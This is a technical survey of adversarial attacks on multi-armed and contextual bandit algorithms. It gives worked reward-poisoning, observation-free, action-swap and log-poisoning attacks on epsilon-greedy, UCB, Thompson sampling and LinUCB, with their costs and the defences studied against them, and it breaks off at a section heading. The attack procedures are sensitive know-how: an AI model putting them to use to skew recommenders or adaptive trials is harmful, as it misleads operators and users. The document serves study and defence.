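# Adversarial manipulation of multi-armed bandit algorithms

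## How a bandit algorithm learns and where its feedback can be altered

A multi-armed bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and observes only the result of the option it chose. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out at different rates. According to the historical notes in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), William Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 for clinical trials, and Herbert Robbins later gave it its modern form. Today bandit algorithms recommend articles and films, choose advertisements to display, assign patients to treatments in adaptive clinical trials, and select routes or connection settings in computer networks.

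In all of these areas, the results come from outside the algorithm. A reader clicks, a hospital reports how a patient fared, or a router reports a delay. Someone who controls or falsifies those results can influence the algorithm's later choices, often by altering very little of the data.

A news site has $K$ articles and room for one at the top of its page. Each visit is one of $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the site shows article $a_t$ and records a *reward* $r_t$, which is 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise. The articles are the *arms*. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses the same example and makes the standard assumptions that each article $a$ has a fixed click probability $\mu(a)$, which the site does not know, and that clicks on different visits are independent. The site does not observe whether a reader would have clicked on another article, so its feedback is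 called *partial feedback*, or *bandit feedback*.

Write $\mu^*$ for the click probability of the best article. The *gap* of article $a$ is $\Delta(a) = \mu^* - \mu(a)$. The *regret* after $T$ rounds is the reward lost by not having shown the best article throughout:

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t) = \sum_{a} \Delta(a)\, n_T(a),$$

where $n_T(a)$ is the number of visits on which the site showed article $a$. Suppose article A has a click probability of 10% and article B one of 5%. Every showing of B costs the site 0.05 clicks on average, so a million visits spent on B cost 50,000 clicks. A site that stays with the wrong article has regret proportional to $T$. Good bandit algorithms hold regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ or $\log T$, so that the loss per visit goes to zero. The formula takes the click probabilities as given; where readers respond to what the site showed them earlier,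 theorists use policy regret, which also counts how the rewards would have differed under other choices.

### Three selection rules

Because feedback is partial, the site has to balance exploration (showing articles it has little data on) with exploitation (showing the article with the best record). The three rules below are the usual ways to do this.

Under *ε-greedy*, the site picks one of $K$ articles uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon_t$ and otherwise shows the article with the highest average reward so far. An article with a poor average appears only in the random rounds, at a rate of $\varepsilon_t / K$. If $\varepsilon_t$ stays constant, the site wastes a fixed share of its visits forever, so theorists let $\varepsilon_t$ shrink. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun et al., 2018) considers the schedule $\varepsilon_t = cK/t$ for a constant $c$. Over $T$ rounds,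 this gives each article only about $c \log T$ random showings.

The *upper confidence bound* rule, UCB, involves no randomness. In its common form, UCB1, the site shows the article with the largest value of

$$\bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n_t(a)}},$$

where $\bar\mu_t(a)$ is the article's average reward so far and $n_t(a)$ the number of times the site has shown it. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the showings accumulate. An article can thus win a round because its average is high or because it has had few showings. Slivkins derives a limit on how often a bad article can win. With high probability every average lies within its bonus of the true click probability. The index of the best article is then at least $\mu^*$, and the index of any other article $a$ is at most $\mu(a)$ plus twice its bonus. If $a$ wins the round, twice its bonus must be at least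 $\Delta(a)$, and rearranging gives

$$n_T(a) \le \frac{8 \log T}{\Delta(a)^2}$$

up to the final showing. For article B, with its gap of 0.05, the limit is about 44,000 showings in a million visits. Ten times as many visits raise it by only a sixth.

*Thompson sampling* goes back to the 1933 paper. The site keeps a probability distribution over each article's click rate, starting from a prior guess and updating it after each showing. In every round it draws one random value from each distribution and shows the article with the highest draw. With little data, the distributions are wide and overlap. If A has 10 clicks from 100 showings and B has 5 from 100, B's draw is higher than A's in about one round in ten (starting from a uniform prior). With 100 and 50 clicks from 1,000 showings each, this happens roughly once in a hundred thousand rounds. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) calls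 Thompson sampling the first bandit algorithm and says that proofs of its performance came only recently, although it often does better than UCB in practice.

### Why false data lasts

All three rules keep regret low by rarely showing articles with poor records, even when those records are false. Suppose the site has shown A and B 100 times each and has logged 10 clicks for A and 5 for B. Someone then deletes six of A's clicks. A's average falls to 4%, below B's 5%, and an ε-greedy site switches to B whenever it exploits. Genuine clicks would correct the error, since A needs only about 20 more showings for its average to overtake B's. But the site now shows A only when it explores at random. With $\varepsilon$ fixed at 10%, A appears on 5% of visits, so the correction takes about 400 visits. With the shrinking schedule and $c = 2$, the twentieth showing comes, on average, around visit 4.4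 million. A larger $c$ would shorten the wait, but the site would show poor articles more often. A site that never explores might never show A again.

A learner with full feedback would recover almost at once. In Slivkins's example of full feedback, an investor buys one stock each morning and can see the closing prices of all the others that evening. If the news site could see what every reader would have done with every article, it would collect the 20 honest observations of A in 20 visits, whichever article it showed. The manipulator would then have to erase about 50,000 of A's clicks to keep A below B for a million visits. Under partial feedback with the shrinking schedule, the six deletions at the start are enough to do this, ignoring random variation.

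Chance alone produces a mild version of the same error. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that each arm's average in such data tends to fall below its true mean. An article that starts with lucky clicks is shown more often, which pulls its average back towards the truth, while one that starts badly is shown less often, so its average stays low. In their smallest example, a site shows two articles once each and gives the third visit to whichever did better, with ties going to article 1. The expected average for article 1 is then too low by $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$. If both articles have a true click rate of 50%, article 1's expected average is 43.75%. The theorem covers greedy, ε-greedy and a variant of UCB, and an appendix extends it to Thompson sampling.

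The bias is downward for an arm and a time that the analyst fixed beforehand. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that the bias can be positive when the analyst stops the experiment at a favourable point or reports only the arm that came out on top. This matters to people who interpret the averages afterwards, but it does not affect the mechanism a manipulator exploits, which operates while the algorithm is still choosing arms.

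More exploration would weaken that mechanism. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates the bias that arises by chance under UCB1 and related rules. Relative to ordinary sampling error, this bias shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log T}$ for every arm except a single best one. Rules that explore more have less bias but more regret. The paper does not study tampering, but the same trade-off applies there, because an efficient algorithm tries to avoid the showings that would expose a false record.

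### One click, from display to update

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service in enough detail to follow a single click through it. In early 2016 the service became the default for logged-in readers of the MSN homepage. It is a *contextual bandit*, meaning that it receives features of the reader before it chooses. On MSN, these were the reader's age, location and the topics of stories they had clicked on. The service used ε-greedy with $\varepsilon$ at 33%. In a two-week comparison with the editors' ordering, it raised the click-through rate by more than 25% on one segment of the page and by 5.3% on another that had ten times the traffic.

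When the page loads, the software starts a record by storing the reader's features $x$, the chosen article $a$ and the probability $p$ with which it chose that article, under a key that identifies the visit. An article's publisher controls its headline and so can influence how often people click. Readers shape their own features through their profiles and past clicks, and the people who run the databases that hold those features shape them too. At MSN, separate processes that predated the bandit system could update the features. Editors could also lock an article in place, overriding the algorithm's choice.

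If the reader clicks, the reader's browser sends the report directly to the service as a web request containing the key and the reward. The operator does not control the reader's computer. A reader who clicks without interest, a program running on that computer, or a worker paid to click can send a report that looks like any other.

Next, a separate service uses the key to join the click to the stored visit. It waits for a set period, ten minutes at MSN, and if nothing has arrived by then, the design provides for a default reward such as zero. Blocking or delaying a report can therefore have the same effect as erasing the click. Jun and colleagues note that an attacker could change the reward during this joining step or later, when the data is transferred to the learning module. Readers have no access to either step, so the manipulator would be an employee, a contractor or an intruder.

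The complete record $(x, a, r, p)$ then goes to storage and to the learning module. MSN loaded a new model every five minutes. Someone with write access can change any of the four entries or add records of visits that never took place. The probability $p$ needs as much protection as the click, because the system divides each reward by $p$ when it estimates how well a way of choosing articles would perform. This corrects for some articles appearing more often than others. With 20 articles on offer and $\varepsilon$ at 33%, an article that is not the current favourite has $p = 0.0165$, so one click on it counts as about 61 clicks. A false click on a rarely shown article gets this weight, and so can a genuine click if someone falsifies its $p$.

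The new model selects the articles for the next readers, and only those articles can receive further clicks. Agarwal and colleagues worried about accidents in this loop and observed some. For instance, clicks on clickbait articles arrive quickly, which could temporarily tilt the system towards such articles without any manipulation.

### What a manipulator can do and wants

Studies of manipulation make very different assumptions about the manipulator, and a defence that works under one set of assumptions can fail under another. Four questions distinguish most of the models.

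What a manipulator can change depends on their access to the system. An intruder in the data pipeline may be able to alter the rewards of genuine visits or the features of the readers. Someone with fake accounts cannot change other people's clicks but can add invented records that pass for valid ones, which researchers call *fake data injection*. An advertiser or author who controls an arm and gains when the algorithm chooses it is called a *strategic arm*, and may simply change what the arm offers without falsifying anything.

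A manipulator can act before or after the algorithm chooses. In a *post-choice attack*, the manipulator sees which article the site chose and whether the reader clicked before deciding what to report. In *pre-choice corruption*, the manipulator must set the altered rewards of all the articles for a round before learning which one the algorithm will pick. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares the two models under their usual names, strong adversary (post-choice) and medium adversary (pre-choice). The order matters when the learner chooses at random, as Exp3 (an algorithm designed for adversarial rewards) does, because a manipulator who must commit early can't be sure which article will be chosen. Against plain UCB the difference nearly disappears, because anyone who knows the earlier rewards can compute the next choice.

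Limits on an attacker's changes can apply to each change or to their total. Jun and colleagues let their attacker subtract any real number from a reward, whereas a manipulator of clicks can only turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. The limit on the total is called the *budget* $C$, and how it is calculated depends on whether the attacker acts before or after the site chooses an article. For a post-choice attack, $C$ limits the sum of the changes to the rewards of the articles that the site showed. For pre-choice corruption, it limits the sum of the largest change to any article's reward in each round, whether or not the site showed that article. Suppressing article A for the whole period therefore uses up budget in every round under pre-choice corruption, but only in the rounds where A appears under a post-choice attack. As a result, two theorems with the same value of $C$ may allow different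 amounts of tampering.

Much of the theory assumes the attacker has a *target arm*, an inferior article that they want the site to show. Other attackers may want to bury a particular article, as a political opponent might, or to do general damage by increasing the site's regret. The party behind a strategic arm wants it to be chosen often and at a profit, and will stop manipulating when the effort costs more than the clicks bring in.

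Jun and colleagues define success for an attacker with a target arm, and later work has largely kept their definition. Let $r_t^0$ be the true reward in round $t$ and $r_t = r_t^0 - \alpha_t$ the reward the learner receives. The attack succeeds if the learner chooses the target arm in $T - o(T)$ rounds, where $o(T)$ is any quantity whose ratio to $T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. The *attack cost* is the sum of the sizes of the changes, $\sum_t |\alpha_t|$. In this report, a *successful attack* must also have a cost of $o(T)$, since an attacker who rewrites a fixed share of all rewards could steer almost any learner.

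Such attacks are possible because, once the target has the best record, ε-greedy with a shrinking $\varepsilon_t$ and UCB show each of the other articles only about $\log T$ times, and the attacker has feedback to suppress only in those rounds. Against both rules, the attacks by Jun and colleagues therefore change the feedback by a total of order $\log T$, while the site's regret grows in proportion to $T$. These results describe long runs. On a site with few visits, the constants in front of $\log T$ may matter more than the logarithm.

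The sum $\sum_t |\alpha_t|$ is also a poor measure when a manipulator uses fake accounts and leaves genuine rewards unchanged, because the size of the attack is then the number of false records. Neither figure includes what the manipulator pays for data access or for each account, or the risk of getting caught.

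## Altering rewards in transit: attacks on ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling

Jun and colleagues start with the easier case of an attacker who knows how good the articles are. They then design post-choice attacks on ε-greedy and UCB for an attacker who does not know this.

### An attacker who knows the true averages

Suppose the site measures reading time instead of clicks. Article A holds its readers for 0.6 minutes on average and article B for 0.5, and the attacker wants B on the page, so B is the target arm. Whenever the site shows A, the attacker subtracts 0.2 minutes from the reading time before the site records it. Whenever the site shows B, the attacker does nothing. In the site's data, A now looks like an article with an average of 0.4. With more articles on offer, the attacker lowers the rewards of each article $a$ other than B by

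$$\alpha_t = \max\{\mu(a) - \mu(B) + m,\ 0\},$$

where $m$ is a small margin, here 0.1.

If the site's algorithm has regret of order $\log T$, it shows each inferior article only about $\log T$ times, and in the altered data A is the inferior article. The attacker changes the reward by 0.2 each time A is shown, so the attack cost is also of order $\log T$, and B appears in all the other rounds. Jun and colleagues need only the regret guarantee for this argument, because it holds for every possible set of averages, including the false one.

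The attacker could instead raise B's rewards by 0.2 minutes. That would also put B ahead, but the site would then show B on almost every visit, and the attacker would have to alter the reward each time, adding about 200,000 minutes over a million visits. If the attacker stopped, unaltered readings would soon bring B's average back to 0.5. Lowering A's rewards requires few changes because the site then rarely shows A.

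An attacker who doesn't know the articles' average rewards might guess a single amount and subtract it from every reward except the target's. Jun and colleagues prove that this works only if the guess exceeds the largest gap by which another article's average beats the target's. In their example the gap is 1. Subtracting 1.2 makes the learner choose the target almost always, while subtracting 0.8 leaves the better article 0.2 ahead. A guess that is far too high still succeeds but changes the rewards more than necessary.

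### Estimating the averages during the attack

A post-choice attacker sees each honest reward before altering it and can estimate the averages along the way. The attack by Jun and colleagues uses those estimates to set a ceiling for A. After each showing of A, its reported average must be no higher than

$$\hat\mu(B) - 2\beta(n_B) - m, \qquad \beta(n) = \sigma\sqrt{2\log\!\left(\pi^2 K n^2/3\delta\right)/n},$$

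where $\hat\mu(B)$ is B's average so far, $n_B$ is the number of times the site has shown B, and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards (their standard deviation, if they follow a normal distribution). The attacker picks the failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the honest averages of all the articles stay within $\beta$ of their true values in every round. If A's average is already below the ceiling, the attacker leaves the new reward alone. Otherwise the attacker makes the smallest change that brings it down.

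The ceiling subtracts $\beta$ twice because B's average may now be $\beta$ above B's true mean and later fall to $\beta$ below it. This keeps B's average above A's recorded average until the site next shows A, when the attacker can act again.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $m = 0.1$, and the site has shown B 1,000 times with an average of 0.5. Then $\beta$ is about 0.019 and the ceiling is 0.361. A has been shown 22 times, with a reported average of 0.359. The site shows A again and the reader stays for 0.62 minutes. The average over 23 showings will be at or below 0.361 only if the new recorded time is at most 0.41, so the attacker removes 0.21 minutes.

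Against ε-greedy, the attacker can set the margin $m$ to zero. The site then shows B whenever it exploits and A only in random rounds, which the attacker cannot influence. The attacker does not need to know how often the site explores, although the total change it must make to the rewards depends on this. Under UCB, A also has an uncertainty bonus, which the margin must offset.

### The cost against UCB

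For rewards without fixed limits, Jun and colleagues use a version of UCB that shows the article with the highest value of $\hat\mu(a) + 3\sigma\sqrt{\log t / n_a}$. After an attack, A's record stays at least $m$ below B's average. A can win another round only if its bonus exceeds $m$, which requires

$$n_A < \frac{9\sigma^2}{m^2} \log t.$$

To allow for the first rounds, the theorem sets the limit at $N = 2 + (9\sigma^2/m^2)\log T$ showings for each article other than the target. With two articles and a gap of $\Delta$, the attack cost is then at most

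$$N(\Delta + m) + \sigma\sqrt{32\, N \log \frac{\pi^2 K N^2}{3\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

For a million visits, $\log T$ is 13.8. With a gap of 0.1 and the other values as before, $N$ is about 126. The first term is 25.3 minutes, and the second, which accounts for the attacker's uncertainty about the averages, is 24.3. An attacker who removes at most 50 minutes of reading time can therefore make the site show B on all but about 126 of a million visits. The site loses 0.1 minutes on each visit that shows B, nearly 100,000 minutes in total.

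Real reading times vary more than the original noise of 0.1 allows. With $\sigma = 1$ and a margin of 1, A is still shown at most 126 times, but the limit on the total alteration rises to about 380 minutes, still tiny compared with the site's loss. For ε-greedy with the schedule $\varepsilon_t = 2/t$ and the original noise, the limit is about 5 minutes and holds with a slightly lower probability, 90%.

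In simulations the attacks did at least as well as these limits suggest. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, a gap of 0.1 and noise of 0.1, an ε-greedy learner chose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. Random exploration alone would produce about six exceptions in each case, since this schedule explores in only about ten rounds. A UCB learner chose the target in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without it.

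Two is far below the theoretical limit because the first changes are large. After a single showing of B, the allowance $2\beta$ is 0.62 in the worked example, six times the gap. The attacker therefore pushes A's record far down at the start, and the site does not show A again for a long time. Jun and colleagues saw this in their cost curves, which jump at the start and then grow slowly.

### Pushing harder at the start

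A larger margin requires a larger change to the reward at each showing but leaves fewer showings to alter. An attacker who knows the number of visits in advance can use this to choose a margin that reduces the total change. In the example, a margin of 1.1 minutes reduces $N$ from 126 to 3 and the limit on the total change from about 50 minutes to about 6. Jun and colleagues showed that the best fixed margin reduces the total change to order $\sqrt{\log T}$. They left open whether an attacker who does not know $T$ can do as well.

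*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) shows that this is possible, up to a factor of order $\log\log T$. An early version, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), explains the idea for a known $T$. UCB begins by showing each article once. When it first shows A, the attacker lowers A's recorded reward so far below B's average that A's bonus cannot make up the difference before round $T$. With A shown only once, that bonus grows to at most $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, or about 1.1 minutes in the example. The attacker reports about −0.6 minutes for A, and the site never shows it again.

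When $T$ is unknown, Zuo's attacker starts with a smaller margin and multiplies it by $e$, about 2.7, each time A is shown again. UCB's bonus grows so slowly that A is shown at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\log T$ times, rounded up. This limit is two for a million visits and reaches three only at about $5 \times 10^{23}$ visits. The same method works against Thompson sampling.

Zuo compared the attacks in simulations with two arms and a million rounds. The entries are average attack costs in units of reward:

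| Gap | Noise σ | Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 239.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

In the first row, attacking Thompson sampling takes ten times as much reward alteration as attacking UCB because Zuo's learner draws each arm's value from a normal distribution with variance $1/n$, however small the actual noise. After one showing, the draws have a standard deviation of 1, so the attacker has to push A down by several units to keep it from having the highest draw. UCB's bonus shrinks with $\sigma$, so a small push is enough when the noise is low. When the noise is high, UCB takes more alteration to attack than Thompson sampling.

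Zuo also proved lower bounds showing that no attacker can do much better. The total change to the rewards must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log T}$ against UCB and Thompson sampling, and as $\log T$ against ε-greedy with $\varepsilon_t$ proportional to $1/t$. The original attack by Jun and colleagues is therefore close to optimal against ε-greedy. The bounds differ because the algorithms explore differently. UCB uses A's record to determine when to try it again, so a sufficiently bad record can postpone that almost indefinitely. ε-greedy tries A at random whatever its record, and each unaltered reward adds to what the attacker has to suppress. In the early version, Zuo suggested that UCB might be the easiest bandit algorithm to exploit for this reason.

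### Rewards with a lowest possible value

These attacks need little contamination, but they depend on impossible data, such as a reading time of −0.6 minutes or a click value other than 0 or 1. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied UCB when both original and altered rewards must lie between 0 and 1. It proved that an attacker then needs contamination of order $\log T$, which at first sight contradicts Zuo's $\sqrt{\log T}$.

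A lower bound on the reward reconciles the two results. An attacker can do no worse to A than report 0 every time. The UCB rule used by Rangi and colleagues adds a bonus of $\sqrt{8\log t/n_a}$, so A's index equals its bonus when its average is 0. B's average cannot exceed 1, and its bonus is negligible after many showings. As long as the site has shown A fewer than about $8\log t$ times, A's bonus exceeds 1 and the site shows A next. Over a million visits, an attacker therefore cannot keep A below roughly 110 showings. The paper's weaker general lemma guarantees every arm at least $\log(t/2)$ showings by round $t$, whatever rewards the learner sees, once $t$ is large enough.

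Each of these showings brings an honest reward, and the attacker has to cancel enough of them to keep A's average down. When rewards are bounded, the attacker can't replace many small changes with a single extreme value. Rangi and colleagues prove that UCB's regret grows more slowly than $T$ if the contamination stays below order $\log T$. They note that an attacker could succeed with less contamination if rewards were unbounded. A site that rejects values outside the possible range therefore raises the contamination an attacker needs from the lower level in Zuo's attack to order $\log T$.

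That is still very little. Rangi and colleagues also describe a simple attack that matches their lower bound, in which the attacker reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner chooses anything but the target. The attacker does not have to estimate anything, but the amount of alteration needed rises steeply when the target has a low average reward. Suppose article A has a click rate of 10% and B one of 5%, and the site uses UCB1 for a million visits. If the attacker erases every click on A, the site still shows A about 9,000 times before A's bonus falls far enough. The attacker erases about 900 clicks, and the site loses nearly 50,000. This ratio of loss to alteration is much less extreme than in the reading-time example, because B's click rate is only 5%, so even an article with no clicks trails it by only 0.05.

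### Attackers with less information

Jun and colleagues wrote a separate attack for each algorithm. An outsider may not know which one the site runs. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed that requirement. Besides attacks on stored data, which matter more for a news recommender that learns from daily logs, they propose an online attack in which the attacker keeps a private record of the honest rewards. When the site shows A, the attacker subtracts

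$$\max\{\hat\mu(A) - \hat\mu(B) + \beta(n_A) + \beta(n_B),\ 0\},$$

where both averages come from the private record. This amount is a cautious estimate of the true gap, high enough to put A behind B and smaller as the data accumulate. The attacker is thus imitating the one who knows the averages. Liu and Shroff prove that the attack succeeds, at a cost of order $\log T$, against any algorithm whose own regret is of order $\log T$ with high probability.

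In their simulations of 100,000 rounds, the general attack had to change rewards by slightly more in total than the specialised attack did against ε-greedy, and by much more against UCB. The gap was larger for UCB because the general attack cannot exploit UCB's tendency to avoid an article after one terrible result.

Liu and Shroff conclude from the theorem that no good bandit algorithm can withstand an adaptive attacker of this kind. Zuo cites a more exact form of this result from He and colleagues. If an algorithm has regret $R(T)$ on uncorrupted data, some post-choice attack with a budget of order $R(T)$ makes its regret grow in proportion to $T$. An algorithm can therefore become more resistant only by accepting more regret when nobody is attacking.

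All these attackers see which article the site chose. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed an attack that works through pre-choice corruption and never uses the learner's choices. It has three phases:

1. Every arm pays 0. The learner cannot tell the arms apart, so it keeps trying all of them and collects many zeros for the best one.
2. The target pays 1 and every other arm still pays 0.
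3. The attacker stops.

Their example has 50,000 rounds and two arms with true averages of 0.9 and 0.8, the second being the target. Against UCB, the first phase takes 34 rounds and the second 66. In the first phase, each arm receives about 17 rewards of zero. In the second, the learner always chooses the target, whose observed average rises to 66/83, or 0.795. Unaltered rewards then keep it near 0.8. The better arm has an observed average of 0 and, in this version of UCB, a bonus of $\sqrt{\log 50{,}000/17}$, which is also about 0.80. The target's small bonus puts it just ahead, at about 0.81, so the learner almost never returns to the better arm, even though the attacker alters no rewards after round 100.

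Corrupting 100 rounds was also enough against Thompson sampling, while ε-greedy took 300. Xu and colleagues count corrupted rounds, so these figures are not directly comparable with the attack costs above. The rewards stay between 0 and 1, so a range check would not detect the attack.

The attacker has to choose the lengths of the phases to suit the algorithm and the target's average. A modified version of the attack estimates that average during the first phase. The attacker also has to alter more rewards when the learner explores more at random. If the 150 zero rounds against ε-greedy divide evenly, the better arm starts with 75 zeros and needs 600 showings with unaltered rewards to bring its average back above 0.8. With two arms and $\varepsilon$ at 33%, the rate in Microsoft's news service, random exploration would provide those showings in about 3,600 rounds.

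Xu and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of these algorithms to their use of plain averages. They call an algorithm *mean-based* if its choices depend only on each arm's average reward and how many times it has been played, and if it favours arms with higher averages and tries apparently inferior arms less as their data accumulate. For every mean-based algorithm with low regret on uncorrupted data, they prove that there is some problem on which corrupting a small number of rounds produces regret proportional to $T$. They note that Exp3, which is not mean-based, withstands such attacks.

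An attacker might also change which article is shown instead of altering the rewards. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) considers an attacker who intercepts the site's instruction to show A and displays a worse article, C. The site credits C's poor result to A. If the attacker does this whenever the site chooses anything but the target, every other article's record comes to resemble that of the worst one. The attacker does not need to know in advance which article is worst, and against UCB the number of swaps is of order $\log T$. However, the attack requires an article worse than the target. With only A and the target B, the attacker could make A look as bad as B but no worse.

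Liu and Lai's defence requires the site to know an upper limit on the total attack. The site then widens each article's bonus by the largest error that an attack within this limit could cause, so a tampered record alone cannot rule an article out. The defence's regret is at most of the order of $\log T$ or the assumed limit, whichever is larger. This is compatible with the result Zuo cites, because the site explores more even when nobody attacks, and an attacker who exceeds the limit can still succeed.

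### Who could rewrite every reward

These attacks require so little total change to the rewards that access is the main obstacle. The attacker has to alter rewards only when the site shows an item other than the target, but cannot know in advance when it will. The adaptive attacks therefore need continuous access to the reward stream and, in most cases, the ability to respond before the next update.

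Access to only some of the reports can be enough if rewards are unbounded, since an attacker who intercepts one report in ten can change that report by ten times as much. This does not work with clicks, which are bounded. Suppose the attacker can erase a share $q$ of A's clicks. A's apparent click rate is then $10\% \times (1-q)$, which stays above B's 5% as long as $q$ is below one half. An attacker who controls fewer than half of the reports on A might delay the site's discovery that A is better, particularly at the start, but could not prevent it indefinitely by erasing clicks.

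Rangi and colleagues describe the attacker as a "man in the middle" on the connection between the environment and the learner, and mention secure channels as the usual protection. Encryption and authentication would stop an outsider on the network from forging a reading time, but not an employee who can edit the data after it arrives. They also wouldn't necessarily stop someone from blocking reports. In a system like Microsoft's, which records a missing click as a zero after a time limit, anyone who can identify and drop the reports about A can carry out the zero-reward attack without forging anything.

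Some features of real services increase the total change an attacker must make to the rewards. News sites add articles every day, and the attacker has to suppress each new rival of the target while it is collecting its first data. Constant exploration has an even larger effect. Jun and colleagues' result that the total change grows logarithmically against ε-greedy assumes that $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks, but Microsoft's news service kept it at 33%. With 20 articles and a fixed $\varepsilon$ of 33%, A appears on 1.65% of visits even when it has the worst record on the site. Over a million visits, ignoring differences between readers, that means 16,500 showings and 1,650 clicks on A. The attacker must erase at least half of those clicks, about 825, and continue at this rate for as long as the attack lasts.

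The attack cost now grows in proportion to $T$, so the attack does not count as successful by the usual definition, but the attacker may still find it worthwhile. If A is the only article better than B, those 825 deletions move the site's 670,000 exploiting visits from A to B, and the site loses about 33,500 clicks.

All of the experiments described here used simulated arms and gave the attacker complete access to the rewards. An attacker who can only open accounts and click has to add their own records, with values the site will accept. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) takes this approach.

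## A personalised news recommender: altered logs, rewards and user features

A news site that knows something about its readers can choose a different article for each of them. An attacker can then pursue a narrower goal, such as showing one article to readers with particular political interests. The attacker can also falsify the readers' features, because the site now uses them along with past clicks to choose articles.

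Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, considered a news site that retrains its recommender each night. During the day, the site chooses articles by a fixed rule and stores the reader's features, the article shown and the reward for each visit. Before the nightly update, an intruder alters some of the stored rewards so that the next day the site shows an article of the intruder's choice to the readers the intruder has targeted. Most of the attackers described so far had to intercept rewards as they arrived. This intruder needs access only once and can study the whole log first, but has to know the site's algorithm and its settings.

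### How the site predicts a click

A reader arrives with features $x$, a list of $d$ numbers. In the linear model that Ma and colleagues use, each article $a$ has its own unknown vector $\theta_a$, and showing it produces the reward

$$r_t = x_t^\top \theta_{a_t} + \eta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is random noise with a mean of zero. Suppose the first feature measures interest in politics and the second interest in sport. An article with $\theta_a = (0.10, 0.02)$ then has a click rate of 10% among readers who care only about politics, with features $(1, 0)$, and 2% among those who care only about sport, with features $(0, 1)$.

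The site estimates $\theta_a$ by ridge regression. It puts the features of everyone who has seen article $a$ into a matrix $X_a$, one row per visit, and their rewards into a vector $y_a$. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta_a = V_a^{-1} X_a^\top y_a, \qquad V_a = X_a^\top X_a + \lambda I.$$

The constant $\lambda > 0$ pulls the estimate towards zero, so a few records can't produce extreme values. If every past reader cared about only one of the two subjects, $\hat\theta_a$ would consist of two click rates, one per subject, each equal to the number of clicks divided by the sum of $\lambda$ and the number of showings.

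LinUCB, the contextual version of UCB, shows the article with the highest value of

$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + b_a(x), \qquad b_a(x) = \alpha_a \sqrt{x^\top V_a^{-1} x}.$$

The bonus $b_a(x)$ is large when few readers like $x$ have seen the article, and $\alpha_a$ sets its overall size.

### Altering the log overnight

Let $x^*$ be the features of the targeted reader and $a^*$ the target article. The attacker adds a vector of changes $\Delta_a$ to the rewards stored for each article and looks for the smallest changes that work:

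$$\min_{\Delta} \sum_a \lVert \Delta_a \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to}$$

$$x^{*\top} V_{a^*}^{-1} X_{a^*}^\top (y_{a^*} + \Delta_{a^*}) + b_{a^*}(x^*) \;\ge\; \epsilon + x^{*\top} V_a^{-1} X_a^\top (y_a + \Delta_a) + b_a(x^*)$$

for every other article $a$, where $\epsilon$ is a small margin. This is a quadratic programme, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints that standard software solves quickly. The constraints are linear because the attacker leaves the features alone. The matrices $V_a$ and the bonuses therefore stay as they were, and each predicted reward is a weighted sum of stored rewards.

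The recommender weights the record of each past reader $x_i$ by $x_i^\top V_a^{-1} x^*$ in its prediction for $x^*$. With only two articles, the best attack changes each reward in proportion to this weight, upwards for the target article and downwards for its rival. Most of the changes therefore fall on readers similar to the targeted one. Readers with opposite features have negative weights, so the attacker moves their rewards in the opposite direction.

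Ma and colleagues observed this pattern in simulations with five arms and 1,000 stored rounds. In one run, the attack raised the target arm's score from 0.097 to 0.605, lowered the two highest scores from 0.959 and 0.818 to 0.604, and left the other two arms unchanged. All 100 attacks succeeded. In the median attack, the changes were 26% as large as the rewards, with both measured as the square root of the sum of squares. This figure measures the size of the changes, not the number of altered records, although the paper describes it as manipulating about 26% of the rewards.

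The programme has a solution unless some rival article $a$ satisfies both

$$X_{a^*} x^* = X_a x^* = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad b_{a^*}(x^*) < \epsilon + b_a(x^*).$$

Suppose the targeted reader cares only about sport, and the site has shown both articles only to people who care only about politics. The stored rewards then have no weight in the predictions for this reader, so both predictions are zero whatever the attacker writes in the log, and the bonuses decide which article the site shows. The attacker would have a reward to alter if the site had shown either article even once to someone with some interest in sport. More data therefore makes the site easier to attack in this respect, and Ma and colleagues expect that with a typical log an attacker could target almost any reader. However, their theorem allows rewards of any size, so it does not guarantee success when each reward must be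 a click or no click.

### The Yahoo! experiment

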